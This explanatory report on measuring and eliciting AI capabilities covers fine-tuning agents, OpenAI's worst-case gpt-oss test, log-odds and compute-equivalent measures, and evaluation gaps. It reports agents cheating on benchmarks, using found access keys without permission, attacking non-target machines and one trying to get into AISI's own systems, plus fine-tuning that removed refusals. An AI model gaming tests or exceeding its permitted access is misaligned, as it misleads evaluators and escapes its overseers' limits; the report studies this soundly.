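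One of the most dramatic gains was on DeepSWE, another software benchmark, where the 397-billion-weight model rose from 8 per cent in version 1.0 to 56 per cent in version 1.5, and the 35-billion-weight model rose from 0 to 22 per cent. But the earlier versions had solved more than three quarters of SWE-bench Verified, so their near-zero scores on DeepSWE may partly reflect problems with the test set-up.

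### AI agents that do the fine-tuning

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can do fine-tuning that used to require a person with the right skills. The agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 chip. It has to find or create training data, choose a method, run the training and check the results. In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the base models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

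By November the gap was smaller, at least for one model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights. The base version averaged 4.5 per cent, the version trained by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5, and Alibaba's official version averaged 44.8. Sol closed about four fifths of the gap between the base and official versions. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from March, which average over several base models.

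Much of the improvement comes from teaching the base model to answer in the required form. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options, the base model scored 4.9 per cent, below the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Sol's version scored 30.5 per cent, and Alibaba's 33.3. Most of Sol's gain therefore required only that the model give a readable answer. The improvement on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, from 21.1 to 75.0 per cent is more convincing because the answers can't easily be guessed.

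Agents also have an advantage in this comparison because they can train a separate model for each benchmark, while the official version has to handle every kind of request. On a test of calling software tools correctly, Sol's version scored 93.5 per cent and the official one 84.0. On ArenaHard, which tests open-ended chat, Sol's version scored 13.6 and the official one 49.2. A malicious user may only need a model that is good at one task, so high scores on single benchmarks matter for safety even when the average is poor.

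*PostTrainBench* describes agents that cheated by training on the test questions, downloading the official model instead of training their own, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission. Unless testers catch such cases, the scores overstate what agents can achieve. Scaffolds may raise genuine scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved results by organising the agent's search for data or its training runs.

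### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

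The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web as it reasoned. The training data included science questions, material made with specialists, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.

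The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of 20 per cent. METR would call the original zero a spurious failure. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the model no longer refusing and to the browsing tool.

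Fine-tuning made little difference in hacking. Training gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges raised its score on professional-level ones by no more than chance could explain. In simulated networks, it solved nothing without hints. It did not try to use the web in 74 per cent of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with tools or giving up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security. Training on successful runs by another model, or having gpt-oss choose the best of several actions at each step, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 per cent on the professional set.

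OpenAI compared these results with its closed model o3, which it had judged below its "High" danger level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, did worse on the rest of them, and roughly matched o3 on four tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation. It never beat o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level in either area.

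This was a far more demanding test than checking whether the released model refuses, but it may still have underestimated what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small data sets, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training text, and the researchers did not try adding it back. They found that gpt-oss was as good at biology as another OpenAI model trained with twice as much biology-related text, which suggests that adding more would not have easily improved it.

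The comparison with other open models is also uneven. OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers already had, and found that on most biology tests another open model scored at or near the level of the released version. But it did not fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn that the relative result does not guarantee that the absolute risk is low. A series of releases could each add a little risk and together cross the danger level.

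No outside team appears to have published a version of gpt-oss that is more capable than OpenAI's own at biology or hacking. This is only weakly reassuring, because people with harmful aims have little reason to publish, and better models to fine-tune soon became available. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' capabilities, and safeguards barely impeded its tests of open models.

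Ornith-1.0's results are some evidence that a different kind of fine-tuning might have improved gpt-oss more. Wallace and colleagues found that weak general skills as an agent were holding gpt-oss back, but they trained it specifically on hacking. They thought further training was unlikely to improve those skills much because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent. But Ornith-1.0 scored 24 points higher than Qwen3.5-397B on command-line tasks. Qwen may have had more room to improve than gpt-oss, so the result doesn't show how much gpt-oss would have gained.

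### Whether fine-tuning reveals ability or adds it

Muennighoff and colleagues think their 1,000 examples activated a reasoning ability that Qwen already had from its original training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the result. A grading model marked only 53.6 per cent of the example solutions as correct, which supports this view because Qwen can't have improved mainly by learning the right answers. However, each example was a long piece of reasoning from a stronger model, and 1,000 of these could also teach methods that Qwen lacked. When the researchers had the original Qwen answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it still scored lower than s1.

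Interconnects argues more broadly that most training after the initial stage brings out abilities the model already has. It compares a developer to a Formula 1 team, which can gain more speed by refining a car during the season than by building a new one. The open model OLMoE, for example, raised its average score from 35 to 48 through better later training, with most of the original training unchanged. Interconnects accepts that later training can also teach new skills, but it is hard to know whether a skill is new because nobody can easily check everything in the original training data.

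In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared the share of problems that models solved at least once in k attempts (pass@k) before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts, often in the hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

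Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems, and that after training it always solves seven and never solves the other three. Its one-attempt score rises from 5 to 70 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model still solves only seven. Training has made the model far more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. The mechanics of GRPO would suggest the same result, since the method can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails.

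Lucky guesses weaken the argument for some tests. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 23 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. But Yue and colleagues examined some of the reasoning by hand and found the same pattern on programming tasks, where guessing rarely works. They also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could extend the range of problems a model solves, which fits DeepSeek's results with the 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

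Even if reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, it helps a lot when nobody can tell which of 256 answers is right. In hacking, success is easy to recognise, so the base model with many attempts may be nearly as useful as the trained one.

In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with rewards assigned at random. Its MATH500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the weights. The researchers linked much of the gain to Qwen's existing tendency to reason in computer code, which became more frequent with training. Random rewards generally did little for Llama and other models without that tendency.

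Later work traced part of the effect to contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 the first part of MATH500 questions and found that it could often complete the rest word for word, which Llama rarely could. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave a consistent improvement. Some of the apparent ability was therefore probably memory of the test, though training with correct rewards could still produce real progress. This also casts some doubt on s1's MATH500 gain, since s1 started from a Qwen2.5 model.

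Part of a gain can also come from learning to finish answers within a token limit. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained three small open models by reinforcement learning and cut off their answers at a fixed number of tokens. The trained models became more accurate within the limit but benefited less from higher limits. The researchers deliberately set the limits so low that the untrained models often ran out of tokens on the competition problems used for testing. At such a limit, a model that has only learned to write shorter answers will score higher even if it is no better at mathematics.

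*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually clear evidence that fine-tuning can reveal ability, because its method used no correct answers. Base models from the Llama 3 family labeled their own training data. The procedure starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels so that the model can predict each one from the others and the labels don't contradict each other, for example by marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. After fine-tuning on these labels, the model judged mathematical solutions and factual claims as accurately as a model trained on the correct labels.

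Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method should fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and did not tell the model. The model did no better than guessing, because it could not have learned this preference from its original training. Together, the two results show that the method draws on what the model already knows. But they concern tasks with only two possible labels, and it is much less clear that a model could teach itself to carry out a long attack this way.

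### A measure in bits

Accuracy before and after fine-tuning can't show whether training revealed an ability or added it, because either can produce the same scores. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much useful information the model absorbs from its training data. If the model needs very little of this information to improve, it probably had the ability already.

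The measure uses the model's loss on each example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a model that is certain of it has a loss of 0. For n training examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

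where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new test examples. The sum is the total number of bits the model needed while it was learning. Subtracting n × L removes the bits that the finished model would need anyway for the same number of examples.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 1 bit per example on a yes-or-no task, and both reach a loss of 0.1 after training on 1,000 examples. The first identifies the task after ten examples, and its loss then drops to 0.1. Its total loss is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits. Subtracting 100 bits, the total for 1,000 examples at the final loss, gives an EDL of 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its average loss is 0.55, its total is 550 bits, and its EDL is 450 bits. Both models improve by the same amount, but training seems to have elicited the ability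 in the first and taught it to the second.

The distinction matters for safety because it affects who could produce the jump. If an ability is latent, people with little data or computing power may be able to bring it out. If training has to teach it, they need more of both, and the amount is easier to predict. The number of examples is a poor substitute for EDL here, because one of s1's examples can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning. A set of 1,000 may therefore carry far more information than 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

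EDL has weaknesses as a practical test, partly because it depends on the training method as well as the model. If a badly chosen setting made the first model take 100 examples instead of ten to recognise the task, its EDL would rise from 9 to 90 bits, although its latent ability would be the same. Learning the answer format also adds bits early in training. Training on random labels gives an EDL close to zero because it teaches nothing that carries over to new examples, so a low EDL suggests latent ability only if the test score has also improved.

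Donoway and colleagues support the theory with simplified models of learning, and they do not set a number of bits at which eliciting becomes teaching. A dangerous skill might also appear in only a few examples, which would count for little in an average. EDL requires a finished training run, so it can help explain a jump in capability but can't predict its size.

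## How to measure the size of a jump

Researchers usually report a jump in percentage points, the later score minus the earlier one. The difference shows that a model did better on one benchmark, but it is a poor guide to how much the model improved or whether the gain was larger than one on another benchmark.

### Equal points, unequal gains

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a model that goes from 5 to 30 per cent solves 25 more tasks, and so does one that goes from 70 to 95. The first model probably solved the easiest of its 95 remaining tasks, while the second had to solve 25 of its last 30, which were presumably hard. If five tasks are faulty, as is quite possible on a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, 95 per cent is also the highest score a model can legitimately get.

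Point differences are also a less reliable measure of capability near the ends of the scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that scores close to 0 or 100 per cent do little to show which of two models is more capable, because models of widely different ability can get nearly the same score.

### Change in log-odds

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Taking the logarithm of the odds stretches out the ends of the scale. For a score that rises from p₁ to p₂, the change is

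Δ = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

In METR's GPT-4 experiment of March 2024, OpenAI's further training raised the score from 5 to 30 per cent. The odds rose from 5/95 (0.053) to 30/70 (0.429), a factor of 8.1, so the log-odds rose by the natural logarithm of 8.1, or about 2.1. METR's best scaffold then raised the score from 30 to 38 per cent. The odds rose from 0.429 to 0.613, a factor of 1.43, and the log-odds rose by about 0.36. The first gain is about three times the second in percentage points and nearly six times the second in log-odds.

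The log-odds shift of 2.1 is uncertain because METR gave the starting score of 5 per cent a margin of two points either way. The shift would be 2.6 from a starting score of 3 per cent and 1.7 from 7 per cent. Log-odds are undefined for a score of zero, so they can't measure GPT-4's improvement on a set of 574 SWE-bench tasks, none of which it solved at first.

The reason for using log-odds comes from a model of how test scores behave. To put 38 benchmarks on one scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that

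score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The log-odds of the score are then simply α(C − D). When the AI model improves and the benchmark stays the same, D cancels out, and the change in log-odds is α times the change in capability.

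On this assumption, going from 70 to 95 per cent is the same gain as going from 5 to 30, because the curve is symmetrical. Both are shifts of 2.1. Going from 40 to 65 is also a rise of 25 points, but a shift of only 1.0. Because α differs between benchmarks, equal shifts on an arithmetic test and a software test may not be equal gains in capability.

Multiple-choice scores also need to be corrected for guessing. On a test with four options, random guessing scores about 25 per cent. A rise from 30 to 55 per cent is a shift of 1.0 in log-odds if the tester uses the raw scores. If the tester first rescales them so that 25 per cent becomes zero and 100 per cent stays at 100, they become 7 and 40 per cent, and the shift is 2.2.

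Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that the measured distance between two models depends on the S-shaped curve, and that other curves fit the data just as well. Lewis adds that even a perfect scale of success at answering maths questions would not be a scale of ability at maths. This seems right, but it weakens claims about AI in general more than comparisons on one benchmark.

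### Change in time horizon

A time horizon gives the gain in units that people outside the field can picture. The horizon comes from an S-shaped curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The size of a jump is the number of doublings, log₂(h₂/h₁). AISI's hacking horizon, which uses an 80 per cent success rate, rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours with a larger token budget. That is a factor of six, or 2.6 doublings.

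Counting minutes instead of doublings gives strange results. Lewis points out that METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, even though it was only 1.3 doublings.

The main drawback is that the data is expensive. A horizon requires human completion times for many tasks of different lengths, and few of the benchmarks where people have found jumps include these times.

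### Months of frontier progress

A jump can also be measured by how long the best new models would have taken to deliver the same improvement. If the best models improve by r units a year, a gain of g units equals 12 × g/r months of progress.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which builds on the work of Ho and colleagues, is one such scale. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the frontier gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The same five-point gain therefore equals about seven and a half months of progress at the old pace and four months at the new one.

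The pace has probably risen again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, five points would equal two months of progress, so a jump expressed in months needs a date to be interpreted correctly.

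Some of the 2024 acceleration may come from the tests. Lewis notes that benchmarks released since then separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady progress look faster. Jumps also differ in breadth, since a scaffold that helps with puzzle games raises scores on one benchmark, while a year of new models raises them on nearly all.

### Compute-equivalent gain

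In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed training compute as a common unit for measuring enhancements. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and an enhancement raises its score to p*. If a model of the same family without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

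For example, if each doubling of training compute adds 5 points and an enhancement adds 15, matching the enhancement takes three doublings, so the gain is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The gain depends heavily on how many points each doubling adds. If each adds only 3, the same 15 points take five doublings and the gain is 32.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. In one case, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model trained to check solutions picked the best. The pair beat a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 that gave a single answer. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Where a paper had tested at least three sizes of plain model, they could instead fit a curve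 of score against compute and read off C′.

They sorted the enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each, with the one-time compute it requires as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the enhanced model as a multiple of the plain model's.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1 per cent | 1 |
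| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several lines of attack on a programming problem | Over 10 | None | 80 |
| Choosing solutions | A checker that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on maths | 0.05 per cent | 200 |
| Data | Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5 per cent | 1 |

Most of the enhancements in the paper were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold one. Epoch AI's summary of the paper reported this as the much-quoted range of 5 to 20 times, although its own text gives 5 to 30, and many of the underlying figures are minimums. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. That figure excludes staff time, which for some methods included thousands of hours of human labelling.

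The best reason for caution is that the paper's second estimate for chain of thought was much lower than its first. The first estimate, 9, comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. More training compute therefore improved the models less than it should have, which made chain-of-thought prompting look better by comparison. With a different family of models and less mathematical tasks, Davidson and colleagues got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight data sets. On the eighth, the larger plain model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula gave a meaningless 0.05.

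Davidson and colleagues list other weaknesses. Researchers may choose benchmarks that flatter their method, and an enhancement may be worth more or less on a larger model. Extra training compute also tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas an enhancement such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic. They also suspect that enhancements for the same task overlap, so the gains should not be multiplied together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal Anthropic estimate that fits this. It put the combined effect of all post-training enhancements at about threefold a year, far below what a few independent tenfold gains would produce.

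Epoch AI later applied the measure to reasoning models. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond, the doctoral-level science test. Part of that gain came from o1 thinking longer before it answered. In a similar comparison of two Claude models, the extra thinking accounted for roughly half of the gain.

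### When more training would not help

The measure does not work when extra training could not produce the improvement. Suppose a model has to report yesterday's share prices. A search tool raises its score from 0 to 100 per cent, but no amount of compute spent training on older text would do the same, so C′ does not exist. The same problem arises when a model has to repair software but cannot open files. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent with another instead.

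The number stops describing anything real long before that point. As the plain model's curve flattens, each extra point takes more doublings of training compute, and C′ rises steeply. For a model fine-tuned on scientific papers that also voted among many answers, the fitted curve implied a gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Epoch AI adds that there isn't enough training data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than today's. A very large compute-equivalent gain may reflect how little extra training helps on that task more than how much the enhancement does.

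### What inflates a reported jump

None of these measures can correct a bad comparison. The most common problems are:

- The two scores come from different models, or from different versions of one model.
- The set of tasks changed. The reported rise of Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 shrinks by ten points once both scores come from the same games.
- The later test allowed more attempts or a larger budget.
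- The model had seen the answers or could guess them, as a tiny Pythia model seems to have done on maths problems when it had 10,000 tries.
- The tasks were faulty, as in Meta's memory-corruption tests, where an unintended shortcut inflated GPT-4 Turbo's scores.
- The tester gave hints, such as showing the model the one function that contained the flaw.
- The earlier score was out of date or came from a weak set-up.

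The last problem is that a published score may be too low a baseline. In *Sol loves to cheat*, the developer jumploops (2026) describes building a scaffold that scored 89.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.5, against a published 83.8 per cent for the same model. Before announcing the result, jumploops reran OpenAI's ordinary Codex scaffold and it scored 88.8 per cent, so five of the six points had nothing to do with the new scaffold.

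Models also try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported attempts by every model it had analysed on some of its hacking tests. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the test software for the answer. On one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. An automated monitor counted the attempts, and AISI treats the counts as minimums. More capable models did not cheat more often. An attempt doesn't necessarily raise a score. AISI reads the records of its runs by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

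When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. It was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, a bigger difference than AISI got from a twentyfold increase in tokens. METR considers none of the three figures reliable. Cheating is a particular danger when measuring jumps because the later test usually gives the model tools. A model limited to one written reply cannot search for the solution or read the scoring program.

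### The main cases side by side

The table applies these checks to the main cases. Scores are percentages unless marked, and the shift is the change in log-odds. A dash means that the score isn't a share of tasks solved, or that one score is 0 or 100 per cent. The shifts can't rank cases on different benchmarks, but they can correct impressions left by the raw point gains. GPT-4's 8.8-point gain on the medical exam is twice as large a shift as METR's 8-point gain, because GPT-4 started much closer to 100 per cent. The InterCode-CTF comparison has the largest shift and also the most problems.

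| Tasks and model | First and later score | Shift | Time between | Same model? | What may inflate the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith arithmetic, original GPT-3 | 8.1 → 44.3 | 2.2 | Same study, two years after release | Yes | Nothing known |
| MedQA medical exam, GPT-4 | 81.4 → 90.2 | 0.74 | About 8 months | Probably | Five answers per question |
| METR's 195 tasks, GPT-4 | 30 → 38 | 0.36 | Same study, 9 months after the model version | Yes | Larger budget; chance |
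| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo | 2.67 → 28.33 | 2.7 | Within 7 months of the model version | Yes | Larger budget |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9 → 56 | 1.9 | Same study | Yes | 250 attempts |
| Buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | 5 → 100 | – | 2 months | Same name | Ten or more attempts |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 16 → 76 | 2.8 | 2 months | Same name | Twenty attempts; faulty tasks |
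| InterCode-CTF hacking, Gemini 1.0 then GPT-4o with o1-preview | 29 → 95 | 3.8 | 9 months | No | Different model; changed tasks; more attempts; possible leaked answers |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B then s1 | 84.0 → 92.6 | 0.87 | 2024 to 2025 | Retrained on 1,000 examples | Possible leaked answers |
| OpenBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 → 3 of 3 runs | – | Both in 2026 | Yes | Larger budget; right file given in both tests |
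| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 → 38.3 | – | About a month at most | Yes | Nothing known |
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 → 96.2 | – | About a month | Yes | Changed tasks |

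## Whether first tests now come closer to the limit

Researchers disagree about whether first tests now miss less of what a model can do. Some think the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, because developers now train models directly to reason and use tools. Others think it is widening, because newer models make better use of large budgets that most tests don't allow.

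The two sides are partly talking about different gaps. The equal-budget gap is the amount a better set-up can raise a score without using more tokens. The large-budget gap is the further amount the score can rise when that set-up gets far more tokens. Suppose an old model scores 20 per cent in its first test, 35 per cent with the best set-up at the same budget, and 40 per cent with fifty times the tokens. A new model scores 60, 65 and 85 per cent. The equal-budget gap has fallen from 15 points to 5, while the large-budget gap has grown from 5 points to 20.

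### Training that does the tester's work

In an online debate in October 2025, the main defender of the view that the gap between first tests and a model's limit is shrinking argued that reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the easily reached capability in GPT-4's successors. A model trained this way should perform near its best on tasks like those it practised, as long as the test allows about as many tokens as the training did.

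Several earlier results fit this argument. Elaborate prompts now add little on school arithmetic, and simple scaffolds now do nearly as well as complex ones on software repairs. In METR's March 2024 experiment, OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 helped far more than METR's best scaffold. But some of the apparent narrowing of the gap between first tests and the limit may come from benchmarks becoming too easy to show a gain.

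GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, is an exception. Different memory settings almost tripled its score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games without needing extra tokens, so the official test had fallen far short of what Sol could do with the same number of tokens. The official scaffold had not run Sol the way OpenAI trained it. Heavy training may therefore shrink this gap only for testers who run the model much as its developer did.

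Critics replied that companies move on to the next model before they have fully explored the last one, and that in three years people will know methods nobody can name today. A sceptic asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation, and said that many failures, such as failing to fix difficult bugs, look like limits of intelligence. The critics' argument is a good reason to expect first tests to miss some of what each new model can do, but it doesn't show that they miss more than they did with GPT-3, when testers knew much less about prompting.

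### Tasks that are hard to check

The argument from training is weaker for work that a program can't score, such as choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

The person who argued that the gap is shrinking accepted that models might be poorly elicited on such tasks, and proposed a way to estimate how large the gap could be. A tester measures a model's performance on the kinds of task its developer trained it on, then assumes that better elicitation could bring it to the same level on messier tasks. If the model's time horizon is 16 hours on software tasks and one hour on open-ended research, the tester assumes 16 hours for both. This assumption is cautious unless the model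 is better at something its developer did not train it to do.

The bound may be too loose to be very useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their models' performance in real internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure (about five doublings) and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks make models look far more capable than they are in practice. The gap could also exist because the companies' staff have yet to find the best ways to use the models on messy work, and the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

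METR had the same difficulty in its November 2026 update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

METR had added tasks that should take people far longer than its original ones, and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but METR still placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 at "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did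 worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Poor elicitation is hard to detect on tasks like these. A tester working on software repairs can change the scaffold, run a hundred attempts overnight and see whether the score rises. If experts have to read every result, comparing two scaffolds takes hours of their time, so testers will probably try fewer. A low score for judgement may therefore be weaker evidence of a model's limits than an equally low score for coding.

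Measurements on checkable tasks are also becoming less precise. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 80 per cent of METR's tasks. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the 95 per cent interval extended to 60 hours. A cautious tester using performance on trained tasks as a bound would have to start from 60 hours.

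Harder tasks would narrow that interval, but they are expensive. The essay's example is a set of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. By the time the set was ready, it might already be too easy for the newest models.

### Agents that stop with budget to spare

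An experiment from June 2026 showed that agents can leave much of a budget unused. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write poems that a judge would like. The judge was another copy of Opus with hidden preferences. Opus could learn these preferences by submitting batches of poems for scoring, but it had a fixed budget of scores. With a larger budget, Opus used more scores but a much smaller share of the budget.

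The researchers first changed the instructions, telling Opus that the judge's preferences were learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, and adding general advice about testing different ideas. Its final scores rose even though it used no more labels. GPT-5.5, allowed 1,000 labels, improved from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experiment's scale when given only the statement about what was possible.

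They then tried to make Opus use more of its allowance. With one scaffold, they told Opus that the final evaluation would unlock only after it had used 95 per cent of its labels. It did so largely by scoring prompts it had already tested. With another, they saved each submission and told Opus to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with an allowance of 10,000 labels, Opus eventually wrote that it had no useful ideas left. On average, it still had more than half of its labels.

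Restarting the agent worked better. Each time Opus submitted an answer, the scaffold shut it down and started a fresh copy with the saved prompt, the accumulated results and a summary from the previous copy. Restarting and the new instructions together roughly doubled the score at every allowance. Frequent compaction also helped. A manager agent that divided the allowance among assistants and a long general instruction to try hard were more complicated and did not help.

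The researchers fixed the number of labels but not the number of tokens, so some of this gain came with greater token use. Agents allowed 1,000 labels used nearly all of them whether or not the scaffold restarted the agents or compacted their record. Those two methods still improved the score, but they took about 2.4 times as many tokens, which the agents used to analyze each result more.

The new instructions also included information that testers often lack: that a score around 4 was far from the best and that about 9 was achievable. Someone looking for a security flaw, for example, can't honestly tell a model that there is one to find. The experiment used only recent models on one kind of task, so it is evidence that a substantial gap remains, but not that the gap has grown.

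Giving a model a large allowance therefore doesn't guarantee that a test measures what the model can do with all of it. Testers also need to report how much of the allowance the model used and why it stopped.

### Budgets beyond those used in training

The view that the gap is widening rests mainly on AISI's finding that time horizons for hacking rise faster from model to model when the token budget is larger. That trend covers only about a year of releases, and it varies between tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

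*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. This complicates the claim that newer models make better use of tokens. Suppose an old and a new model each gain 5 points whenever the budget doubles from a million tokens. If the old model stops improving at 2 million, it gains 5 points. If the new one keeps improving until 32 million, it gains 25. The gap between the score at a million tokens and the best score is five times as large for the new model, although both models gain the same from each doubling.

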